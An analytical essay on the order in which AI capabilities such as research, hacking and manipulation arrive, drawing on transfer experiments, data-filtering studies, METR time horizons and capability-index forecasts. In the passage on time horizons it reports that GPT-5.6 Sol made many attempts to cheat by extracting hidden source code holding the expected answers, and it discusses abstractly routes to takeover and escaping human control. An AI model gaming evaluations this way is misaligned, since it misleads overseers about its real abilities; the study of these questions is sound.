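Steady improvement across many tests looks like the growth of a single ability, but a long list of separate skills can produce it too. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure such as addition, and a network either has it or doesn't. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and training should produce the most useful ones first. The model assumes that the share of examples in which the *k*th quantum helps is

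*p*ₖ ∝ *k*^(−(*α*+1))

where *α* controls how quickly usefulness falls along the list. If a network has learned the first *n* quanta, the error it could still remove by learning the rest is roughly

*L*ₙ − *L*∞ ∝ *n*^(−*α*)

If *α* = 1, for example, the first quantum helps in 61 per cent of examples, the tenth in 0.6 per cent and the twentieth in 0.15 per cent. A network with ten quanta lacks the one it needs in 5.8 per cent of examples, and a network with twenty lacks it in 3.0 per cent. The network learns each quantum suddenly, but the later ones each change the average error only slightly, so it falls smoothly.

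If a network has to see 1,000 examples that use a quantum before it learns it, it will need about 164,000 examples in total to learn the tenth quantum and about 658,000 to learn the twentieth. Models that learn from similar data should therefore acquire skills in roughly the same order, and a larger model should learn more of them. A developer can also change the order. If examples of the twentieth quantum were four times as common, the network would learn it at the same time as the tenth.

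Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each gave the network a string of 100 binary digits, and the network had to determine whether three particular digits contained an odd number of ones. Every subtask used its own three digits, so knowing the relevant digits for one subtask didn't help identify those for another. Small networks learned the subtasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while their average error fell smoothly.

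The pattern is less clear in real language models. Michaud and colleagues tracked the errors that a family of open models made in predicting individual words. Some errors dropped suddenly at one model size, but most shrank at several sizes, as they would if each prediction relied on many quanta. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model also usually underestimates how quickly error falls with longer training. A rival model with discrete skills predicts that fall more accurately but conflicts with other observations.

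Even if the quantization model is right, it doesn't settle the dispute, because a quantum can be as narrow as a date or as broad as a method for checking an argument. Research and persuasion will arrive close together if they depend mainly on the same broad quanta. If each depends on rare quanta of its own, the training data will determine which comes first.

### Training on mathematics alone

After pretraining, developers can improve a model's mathematics by reinforcement learning or by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions.

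Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than twenty open models and found that in most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains had not transferred to other subjects. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 13 to 56 per cent, its programming score from 30 to 41, and its graduate-level science score from 43 to 58. Fine-tuning on another model's solutions did almost as well in mathematics and science, but lowered the programming score from 30 to 22 and the score for following instructions from 69 to 42.

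Most strikingly, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the model's score on a set of written planning questions from 11 to 65 per cent. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same base model scored 54 per cent on the same benchmark before any extra training. Most of the apparent gain in the earlier experiment was therefore probably due to how the researchers tested the untrained model. Models straight from pretraining often fail to give their answers in the form a test requires.

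Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, on the same mathematics problems. The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points.

| Test | Qwen, reinforcement learning | Qwen, fine-tuning | Gemma, reinforcement learning | Gemma, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | +18.8 | +48.7 | +2.5 | +5.5 |
| Programming | +5.9 | −10.6 | +0.3 | −21.6 |
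| Graduate science | +4.9 | +13.7 | −2.2 | −5.3 |
| Planning questions | +11.8 | +7.5 | −4.3 | −19.7 |
| Using software tools | −8.2 | −26.8 | +9.3 | −34.0 |
| Following instructions | −6.6 | −44.2 | −1.2 | −45.4 |

With reinforcement learning, planning improved in Qwen and got worse in Gemma, while tool use got worse in Qwen and improved by nine points in Gemma. Gemma gained little in mathematics, so it had less improvement to transfer to other abilities, but that can't explain why its tool use improved. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training raised its planning score further, to 72 per cent, but left tool use and instruction-following below their starting levels.

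Fine-tuning did more damage, although some of the losses are misleading. Both fine-tuned models scored zero on one set of science questions. But Qwen gained 14 points on a harder science test, so it can't have lost its knowledge of science. It more likely gave answers too long or in the wrong form for the scoring program.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results even for closely related subjects. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, trained separate copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, on programming and on questions from other subjects. Training on mathematics improved programming and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on the other subjects did improve mathematics and programming. Hu and colleagues also compared 18 existing models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Accuracy had risen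 by 2.9 points in the subjects the models were trained on and fallen by 3.2 points in others.

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics helps with puzzles but often makes programming worse. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics had little effect outside mathematics, and the largest models became worse at a logic puzzle. But *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that was trained only on puzzles after pretraining. The share of hard mathematics problems it could solve in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 16 to 36 per cent.

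The results are consistent with tasks that share some abilities but not others. Training on puzzles improved mathematics, which could not have happened if the skills had nothing in common. But training on mathematics did not raise all the other scores, as it should have if it had improved a single general ability behind all the tasks. The size of the effect, and even whether it helped or hurt, depended on the model and the pair of tasks. Most of the models were small by current standards, and their training was narrow. Leading developers train on many subjects together, which can prevent some of the losses, so we can't infer from these results how much a frontier model would gain in one subject from training on another.

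### New abilities or better use of old ones

To find out why transfer varies so much, Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies that Qwen used on 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They collected 16 answers to each question from each version. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. About 13 per cent of the answers after this training used a strategy that did not appear in any of the 16 earlier answers to the same question.

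One proposed explanation for this pattern is that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a network picks each of the strategies it already has. Training on mathematics would then help tasks suited to the strategies it makes more common, and harm tasks that need strategies it makes rarer. This would account for gains and losses in the same network without any change in a general ability.

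Letting a model try each problem many times gives a better idea of what it can solve. On the AIME 2024 competition, the trained Qwen model solved 33 per cent of problems on an average attempt, compared with 16 per cent for the untrained one. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, however, the untrained model solved 27 of the 30 and the trained model 25. Training had made correct answers more frequent without increasing the number of problems the model could solve. Training did increase that number on a puzzle called BoxNet, which the untrained model hardly ever solved on a single attempt. The share of puzzles solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 per cent.

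Transfer experiments are hard to use for predicting the order in which capabilities arrive, because training can bring out an ability the model already had. If training on mathematics teaches a model to work carefully through any problem, its planning score may rise even though the planning capability arrived earlier and nobody had elicited it. To tell whether the training created the capability or only elicited it, researchers have to give the model from before the mathematics training equally good prompting and enough attempts, and then see how much better the trained model still scores.

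### The distance from mathematics to people

Cheng and colleagues used eighteen benchmarks, an unusually wide range for such an experiment. The ones furthest from mathematics tested whether the model could answer questions in a conversation, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. None required the model to persuade or deceive anyone.

Research on social skills offers indirect evidence. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that a small model negotiated better after training on negotiation. Prompting the model to set out what the other side was thinking did not help by itself, but training it to do so did. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) concludes that teaching small models to work out what other people believe and want does not give them a general ability to do so. By contrast, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of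 Mind Tasks* (2026) links reasoning to more reliable performance on such tasks.

Both views predict that a model will negotiate better after practicing negotiation directly, so it is more informative to ask whether training on mathematics or science alone improves persuasion. Testing whether a model can infer what a character in a story believes would not be enough to answer this question, because a model could do that perfectly and still be unable to change anyone's mind.

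### Leaving hazardous biology out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested removal by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The test questions were harmless in themselves but covered knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

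On multiple-choice questions, the ordinary model scored 43 per cent and the model with the strictest filter 35 per cent. In a second test, which rated each possible answer separately so that the model could not compare them, the ordinary model scored 36 per cent and the strictly filtered one 24 per cent, about what guessing would produce. Filtering did not consistently lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The ordinary model averaged 56.1 per cent on these, the model with the strictest filter 55.5, and a model with a less strict filter in the last stage of training 57.9.

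The filtered models still did poorly after further training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. When knowledge was instead suppressed in a finished model, the effect soon faded, even if the further training had nothing to do with biology. Suppression is therefore a poor test of whether two abilities are separable, because the suppressed ability may still be there. A model that never saw the relevant text had much less chance to acquire the ability.

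Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. They filtered individual words and parts of words instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Its own written answers to medical questions were correct about a tenth as often as an ordinary model's. It showed no noticeable loss on questions about biology, other sciences or subjects outside science.

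Rathi and Radford also trained smaller models, down to 61 million parameters, to see how the effect changed with size. An ordinary model could predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model after training with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The fraction was larger for smaller filtered models, so the filter became more effective as the models grew.

The widening gap is evidence that, in a subject full of facts, general ability is a poor substitute for having read about it. If general ability could make up for missing data, the gap should narrow as models grow, because a larger model should be better at working out medicine from what it knows of biology. But the models were far too small to do medical research, and reasoning can't supply the name of a drug that a model has never encountered.

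### Why reasoning is harder to remove than facts

The filtered models' loss of facts about viruses doesn't settle the dispute, because both views are consistent with it. In a further experiment, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers and gave the models the summary of each paper, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well, so the filter had left them able to read an unfamiliar passage on the subject and use it, though they lacked the knowledge to answer unaided.

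Filtering training data can therefore delay a capability that depends on specialised knowledge, with little harm to unrelated abilities. The delay may be short if the model can look up what it lacks. Access to papers wouldn't make a filtered model a capable biologist, because planning an experiment also requires practical knowledge that may not be written down anywhere. But the model would still have whatever general reasoning it learned from the rest of its training.

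The quantization model helps explain the difference. A particular fact about a virus helps predict very few passages, and a developer can find most of them by subject. But keeping track of who did what, or noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow, helps predict text on nearly every page, so a filter aimed at those abilities would have to remove most of the data.

Manipulation probably lies between these cases. A developer could filter out sales manuals and accounts of fraud, but a model could still learn about flattery from novels and about bargaining from letters. Small traces of a skill in the training data can be enough for a model to pick up some of it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French, although its developers had trained it on English documents with only occasional French phrases.

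O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text in earlier experiments gave less lasting protection than removing hazardous science. They suggest that filtering works best against precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, and less well against tendencies such as toxicity. For the same reason, filtering may work less well against a tendency to manipulate people. These experiments didn't measure the ability to manipulate, which is separate from the tendency.

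### Disturbing a finished model

Researchers can also alter a finished model and see which abilities suffer. In *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, Luan, Xu and Xu (2026) did this with five open models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. Some directions in a network's weights amplify signals more than others. The researchers exaggerated or reduced these differences by a chosen amount, without further training, and measured performance on 118 groups of questions.

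Strongly exaggerating the differences usually harmed language and deduction more than factual recall. Reducing them had more varied effects. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a moderate reduction raised the score on school mathematics from 32 to 55 per cent but lowered it on a broad, difficult knowledge exam from 45 to 32, so the change did not simply make the model better or worse overall.

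For that result, Luan and colleagues tried nine settings and reported the best one for each task, which will produce some small gains by luck. Luck can't explain a gain of 23 points on more than 1,300 questions, but a change in how the model answers might. The researchers had told it to give only a final answer. If the altered model wrote out its reasoning anyway, it would have scored higher without having become more capable.

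There is clearer reason for caution with the largest model, from the Qwen family. Exaggerating the differences raised its score on a general knowledge test from 35 to 41 per cent. Yet before any change, the same model had scored 69 per cent on a harder exam of the same kind, and a smaller Qwen model had scored 66 per cent on the easier test. The large model's 35 per cent must therefore have been far below its real ability, and the alteration may have done no more than partly fix a problem with the form of its answers.

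Luan and colleagues also tried to explain all the changes in terms of factual knowledge, language understanding and deduction. Another AI model judged how much each group of questions relied on each ability. These ratings accounted for only about a quarter of the variation across the 118 groups. The experiment shows that one disturbance can affect tasks very differently, but it gives little reason to think that the model's workings actually divide into these three abilities. It also lacks the kind of evidence that Molaison and K.F. provided together. To get that evidence, researchers would need one disturbance that damages deduction but spares recall and another that does the opposite, and they would have to check the form of the answers in both cases.

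### A scientist that cannot manipulate

None of these experiments produced a model that was strong at science and weak at manipulation, and none was designed to. Building on the filtering experiments, a developer could try to produce one by training two models of the same size with the same computing power and filtering material about influencing people out of one model's data. After pretraining, both models would get the same practice at research and none at dealing with people.

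The filter would also remove much other text, including novels, history and ordinary conversation. If the filtered model were worse at science, the reason might be that science and manipulation share an ability, or only that the model had less good text to learn from. A third model, trained with the same amount of text removed at random, could help to tell which. Any further drop in the filtered model's science ability would be due to which text the filter removed.

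The tests would also have to be harder than multiple-choice science questions, because the dispute is about original research. Tests of manipulation would have to involve people or other systems with reasons to resist, in settings such as bargaining games where volunteers can come to no harm. O'Brien and colleagues did their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000, and their models answered fewer than half the questions on a broad knowledge test. A model able to do useful research would cost far more, and the developer would have to train several, preferably at more than one size to see whether the gap in manipulation widened or closed.

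The filtered model could score low on manipulation straight after training and still be only a small step away from the ability. The researchers would therefore give the filtered model and the ordinary one the same further training in manipulation and compare how fast they improved. If the filtered model caught up after a few hundred examples, it would resemble Yudkowsky's system that drives red cars and needs only a few changes to drive blue ones. If it still lagged after as much training as a developer could realistically provide, a science-first order would look much more achievable.

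## How shared and separate abilities produce an order of arrival

No experiment has yet shown how far skill at manipulation can lag behind skill at science. Arithmetic can still show what order would follow from a given mixture of shared and separate ability. Let *G*(*t*) stand for the general ability of the best AI system at time *t*. Its level at a particular capability, *k*, is then

*A*ₖ(*t*) = *a*ₖ*G*(*t*) + *s*ₖ(*t*)

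This is Spearman's one-factor model applied to AI over time, with *a*ₖ as the loading on general ability and *s*ₖ as the specific part. The capability arrives when its level reaches a threshold, *d*ₖ. If the specific part stays constant, this happens when general ability reaches

*G* = (*d*ₖ − *s*ₖ) / *a*ₖ

Even if capabilities depend only on one shared ability, they arrive in an order, because some require a higher level of that ability than others. Two capabilities can arrive years apart even if nobody trained either one separately. Someone who holds the shared-ability view can therefore consistently expect long gaps, but can't consistently expect that a developer could change the order by changing the training.

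Capabilities also arrive at different times when they depend on general ability to different degrees. Suppose general ability starts at zero and rises by 15 points a year, and two capabilities each have a threshold of 30. If *a*ₖ is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the first arrives after two years and the second after four.

A pace of 15 points a year is close to the recent pace on the ECI, where Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year on an earlier version of the scale. That is 13 to 16 ECI points a year, depending on which release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130. The thresholds and specific parts in the examples below are invented.

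### When one capability overtakes another

Suppose research has a threshold of 160, hacking has a threshold of 165, and both depend fully on general ability. With no specific parts, hacking arrives 5/15 of a year, or four months, after research.

Now let each capability have a specific part that varies independently along a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between the two specific parts has a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. Hacking arrives first whenever its specific part exceeds that of research by more than 5 points, and the chance of this is

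*P* = Φ(−5 / 5.7) ≈ 0.19

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the chance falls to about one in 5,000. The table shows how the chance of a reversal changes with the distance between the thresholds.

| Distance between thresholds | Average gap | Reversal if specific parts vary by 1 point | By 4 points | By 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
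| 5 points | 4 months | 0.02% | 19% | 33% |
| 10 points | 8 months | almost never | 4% | 19% |
| 15 points | 12 months | almost never | 0.4% | 9% |

Reversals can be common even when a general factor explains most of the variance in test scores. Suppose that across a group of models, general ability has a standard deviation of 12 points and specific abilities have one of 4. The variances are 144 and 16, so general ability accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in each score. Two capabilities with thresholds 5 points apart would still arrive in reverse order about one time in five. The general factor is strong here because the group includes both very weak and very strong models, but the order in which a model reaches two neighbouring thresholds depends on the much smaller differences between its specific abilities.

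If general ability rises twice as fast, the average gap between the arrival of research and hacking shrinks from four months to two. The chance that they arrive in the opposite order stays at 19 per cent, because the specific parts still have to offset the same 5-point difference.

The pace of AI progress at Anthropic may already have nearly doubled. METR examined the company's internal data, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on a benchmark index Anthropic uses had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The finding also relies on unreleased models. thezvi's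 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that, from public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

Faster general progress can change the order if a developer is also training one capability directly. Suppose a system is 30 points short of the level needed for research and 35 points short of the level needed for hacking. General progress adds 15 points a year to both, and special training adds another 5 to hacking alone. Hacking then arrives after 21 months, three months before research. If general progress doubles to 30 points a year and the special training doesn't speed up, both arrive after a year. Rapid general progress therefore gives developers less time to change the order by choosing what to train.

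### Harms that need several abilities or have several routes

A harm that needs several abilities has to wait for the last of them, while a harm with several routes becomes possible as soon as the easiest route opens. If *T*ₖ is the date when ability *k* arrives, the date of the harm is

*T* = the earliest, over all routes, of the latest *T*ₖ on that route

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) discuss a combination of conditions for an AI system acting on its own, including autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence and strategic competence. But they say not every catastrophe requires all of these, because people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy.

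Suppose AI systems learn to hack in month 10, to plan in month 18 and to persuade in month 30. An AI system acting alone could plan and carry out an attack by hacking from month 18, and by persuasion from month 30. A criminal who does the planning himself needs only the hacking, so the harm becomes possible in month 10. If a developer delayed persuasion by five years, attacks that rely on it would come later, but the harm would still be possible from month 10.

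When abilities are partly separate, some harms arrive later and others earlier. Suppose three abilities have the same threshold, and the parts specific to each have a standard deviation of 4 points. A harm that needs all three becomes possible on average 2.7 months later than it would if the abilities were entirely shared, and a harm that needs only one of them, whichever it is, becomes possible 2.7 months earlier. Separable skills are reassuring if a takeover would need many abilities, but less so if there are many different ways to carry one out.

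### Half the time and nearly every time

A capability can work half the time long before anyone can depend on it. METR's time horizons show how large the delay can be. METR gives AI agents software tasks, most of which skilled people have also done against the clock, and fits a curve to the agents' success rates. If *h* is the length of task on which an agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length *t* is

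*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. As METR (2026) explains, the task length for 80 per cent success is then *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's results for GPT-5, which had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes. The first is 5.5 times the second, a difference of about two and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, an agent should reach 80 per cent success on tasks of a given length about ten months after it reaches 50 per cent. This is longer than the gap between research and hacking in the example above. Hacking would start to work half the time about six months before research became dependable.

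Some uses need a success rate far above 80 per cent. Setting *p* to 0.99 in the formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 30 seconds, which would mean a delay of nearly three years between 50 and 99 per cent. But the curve is least trustworthy here, because models sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it doesn't report 99 per cent horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

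How reliable a system has to be also depends on the consequences of failure. A hacker who can try again unnoticed may accept a low success rate, but a hospital can't. Trying again helps less than it would if attempts were independent, in which case five tries at a task with even odds would produce at least one success 97 per cent of the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again helps only with that last group.

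Estimates of the delay between 50 and 80 per cent success on tasks of a given length depend heavily on the curve fitted to the results. METR's standard analysis gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of a little over one hour. METR then altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The improved results lowered the 50 per cent horizon to 9 hours and almost doubled the 80 per cent horizon, because the curve could now fall more steeply. If horizons double every four months, the delay shrinks from about 14 months to about 8.

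The horizons are also imprecise, with confidence intervals that often span a factor of two in each direction. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in mid-2026. METR (2026) found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's many attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) describes a time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that AI can replace with a 50 per cent success rate, which is different from how long an AI can work unattended.

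### Different levels, similar growth

If abilities grow mostly from a shared source, performance should differ across kinds of task but improve at similar rates. The best test so far is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimates time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and separate data on self-driving cars.

Science questions, mathematics contests and programming all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Agents that operated websites and desktop programs had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, but these were growing at a similar rate. A fiftyfold difference is 5.6 doublings, or a little under two years at four months each, which is consistent with METR's judgment that computer use was about two years behind. The threshold model predicts this pattern for a capability that has a low specific part but depends on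 general ability as much as the others do.

The growth rates agree only loosely, however. A horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, while one that doubles every six months grows fourfold. The self-driving horizon grew even more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. But Tesla's driving software is a separate system, so like Stockfish it is poor evidence about general models.

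The choice of benchmarks also limits the test. Computer use was the only domain with such short horizons, and on one of its two benchmarks, the developers traced three quarters of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR points out that benchmark tasks nearly always take little effort to score, which makes them easy to improve on with reinforcement learning. The benchmarks also include almost no persuasion and almost no management, which is one of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

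More recent results cover work that is harder to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

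These results show that judgement is at a lower level, but not how fast it is improving. If judgement is fiftyfold behind programming and improves as fast as programming does, it will reach programming's present level in about two years. If it improves at the pace of self-driving, it will take more than nine years. A forecaster needs several rounds of the same tests to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

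Levels of ability also vary within a single occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded without help on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models. "Automated AI research" therefore has several thresholds, and its date of arrival depends on how many of them a definition requires.

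### Reading many dates from one number

If one number captures most of an AI system's ability, a forecaster can extrapolate that number and predict the others from it. Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores, without using any information about dates.

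They then tested whether the capability index could predict METR's time horizons, which were not part of it. They fitted a line to about 60 per cent of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The median was 62 per cent for individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test. The index therefore predicts the horizon better than most single benchmarks do, as the shared-ability view implies, though METR's software tasks are fairly similar to many of the benchmarks.

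Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better at repairing real software than expected from its general capability, and Gemini models did better than expected on a test that uses images. In the threshold model, these prediction errors are specific parts. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and hacking on the same scale, so a model can have a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155. At a growth rate of 15 points a year, its mathematics is about four months ahead of its general level.

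Ho and colleagues also extended the trend, and expected the best model to reach 4.4 units by October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They converted the 4.4 units into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide because the conversion is exponential. An error of only 0.2 units, about the spread among the ten best models at the time, doubles or halves the horizon.

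According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026), forecasts by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, extrapolate METR's trend to an 80 per cent horizon of between 3 and 125 years of human work. That range covers only 5.4 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the uncertainty about the threshold moves the date by less than two years. If it doubles every 196 days, the average that METR (2026) found for the whole period since 2019, the date moves by almost three years.

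The assumed pace matters more. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80 per cent horizon of about an hour. If a working year has 2,000 hours and horizons keep doubling every four months, they will reach 3 years in 2030 and 125 years in 2032. To get an earlier date, a forecaster has to assume that the doubling time will shrink, for instance because AI speeds up AI research. One version of the *AI 2027* forecast assumed this. A commenter on tdo's post read it as predicting an 80 per cent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, about four times what Opus 4.6 managed soon afterwards. The same scenario may have been too slow on another measure, since thezvi considers METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of it.

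In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's trend and on the ECI greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Using OpenAI's internal data, he finds that the 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than these forecasts implied.

OpenAI's own summary looks more favourable. From March to October, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these four rates gives a 50 per cent horizon that grows from about 50 minutes to more than two hours, but an 80 per cent horizon that grows only from about 13 minutes to 16. Both accounts could therefore be right. Four rates are too few for a precise estimate, and the 80 per cent horizons are far shorter than any of these tasks.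 But the estimates illustrate how the length of task that agents complete half the time can grow quickly while the length they complete dependably grows slowly. In that case the ten-month delay estimated from GPT-5 would be too short, and it would be getting longer.

### Does an ability scale have real units?

All these calculations treat a point of ability as the same amount everywhere on the scale. Lewis objects that nobody has a scale of AI capability for which this is true. A rise from 130 to 140 on the ECI may not be the same increase in capability as a rise from 140 to 150, whereas a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30. Epoch AI, however, describes the ECI scale as linear and says that in theory equal gains should be equally impressive.

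The spacing between models on the ECI comes from the S-shaped curve in its formula. On a benchmark with *α* = 1, that curve counts a rise from 27 to 50 per cent as one unit of capability and a rise from 50 to 88 per cent as two. Other curves fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis accepts that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture. A more serious problem is that even a perfect measure of success on benchmark questions could be a distorted measure of the capability people care about.

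Treating the minutes in a time horizon as units of capability leads to strange conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that step was larger than all previous AI progress, yet it was only 1.3 doublings. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady progress in ability would produce exponential growth in horizons.

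Lewis also doubts the evidence that progress accelerated in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the annual gain in capability rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units around April of that year, and METR's horizons began to grow faster at about the same time. Lewis points out that many new reasoning benchmarks appeared just as developers began to train reasoning models, and that these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's tasks similarly combine a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the trend changes slope near the point where the two sets meet. Both measures could therefore share the same distortion. Lewis calls this argument far from conclusive, but Ho and colleagues' method also detected acceleration 38 per cent of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

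The objection changes neither the order of arrival nor the effect of a faster pace. If someone stretches or squeezes the scale without changing which of any two levels is higher, each system still reaches the same thresholds, so the order and dates of arrival stay the same. If developers produce the same sequence of models in half the time, every gap between arrivals halves, whatever units the scale uses.

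Under Lewis's argument, the 19 per cent chance of reversal is not valid, because it assumes that thresholds are 5 equal points apart and that specific parts vary by 4 of the same points. A forecaster who accepts the argument could instead count how often past capabilities arrived in an unexpected order. Claims that progress has doubled in speed, including the figure of 1.9 for Anthropic, have the same problem unless they rest on something outside the index. Rough comparisons can still be sound. Lewis gives the example of democracy. Nobody has a proper unit for it, but the gap between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States.

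Many decisions require only the order in which thresholds are crossed, not the dates. X < Y means that X arrives before Y, X ≪ Y means that it arrives long before, and X ≈ Y means that the two arrive close together. The science-first history is then research ≪ manipulation, and the all-at-once history is research ≈ manipulation. What counts as "long" depends on the purpose, since a day may be enough to disconnect a server but not to develop a new safeguard. A forecaster can leave a pair unordered when the evidence is poor, and can combine the pairs that are known. If proving theorems < original research, and original research < escaping human control, then proving theorems < escaping human control. Closeness doesn't combine this way. If five capabilities arrive three months apart, each is close to the next, but the first arrives a year before the last.

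## Mathematics, hacking, biology and AI research: the order so far

By December 2026, there was enough evidence to establish some of these relations among mathematics, hacking, biology and automated AI research. The evidence includes both measured results, such as test scores, and developers' declarations that a model has reached a level at which the company's own rules require stronger safeguards. Developers can make such a declaration before anyone has proved that the model has the ability in question.

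OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI wrote that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in hacking. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it wrote that it could not rule out Critical for a coming model, GPT-6 Astra. Less than four weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it believed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Only the last of these statements is a claim about what a model can do, and OpenAI set the threshold itself.

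### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished problems that Epoch AI uses to test models. Professional mathematicians wrote the 50 original problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, and these can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The best model scored about 5 per cent when the tier opened in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13 per cent, GPT-5.2 Pro 31 per cent (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.4 Pro 38 per cent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

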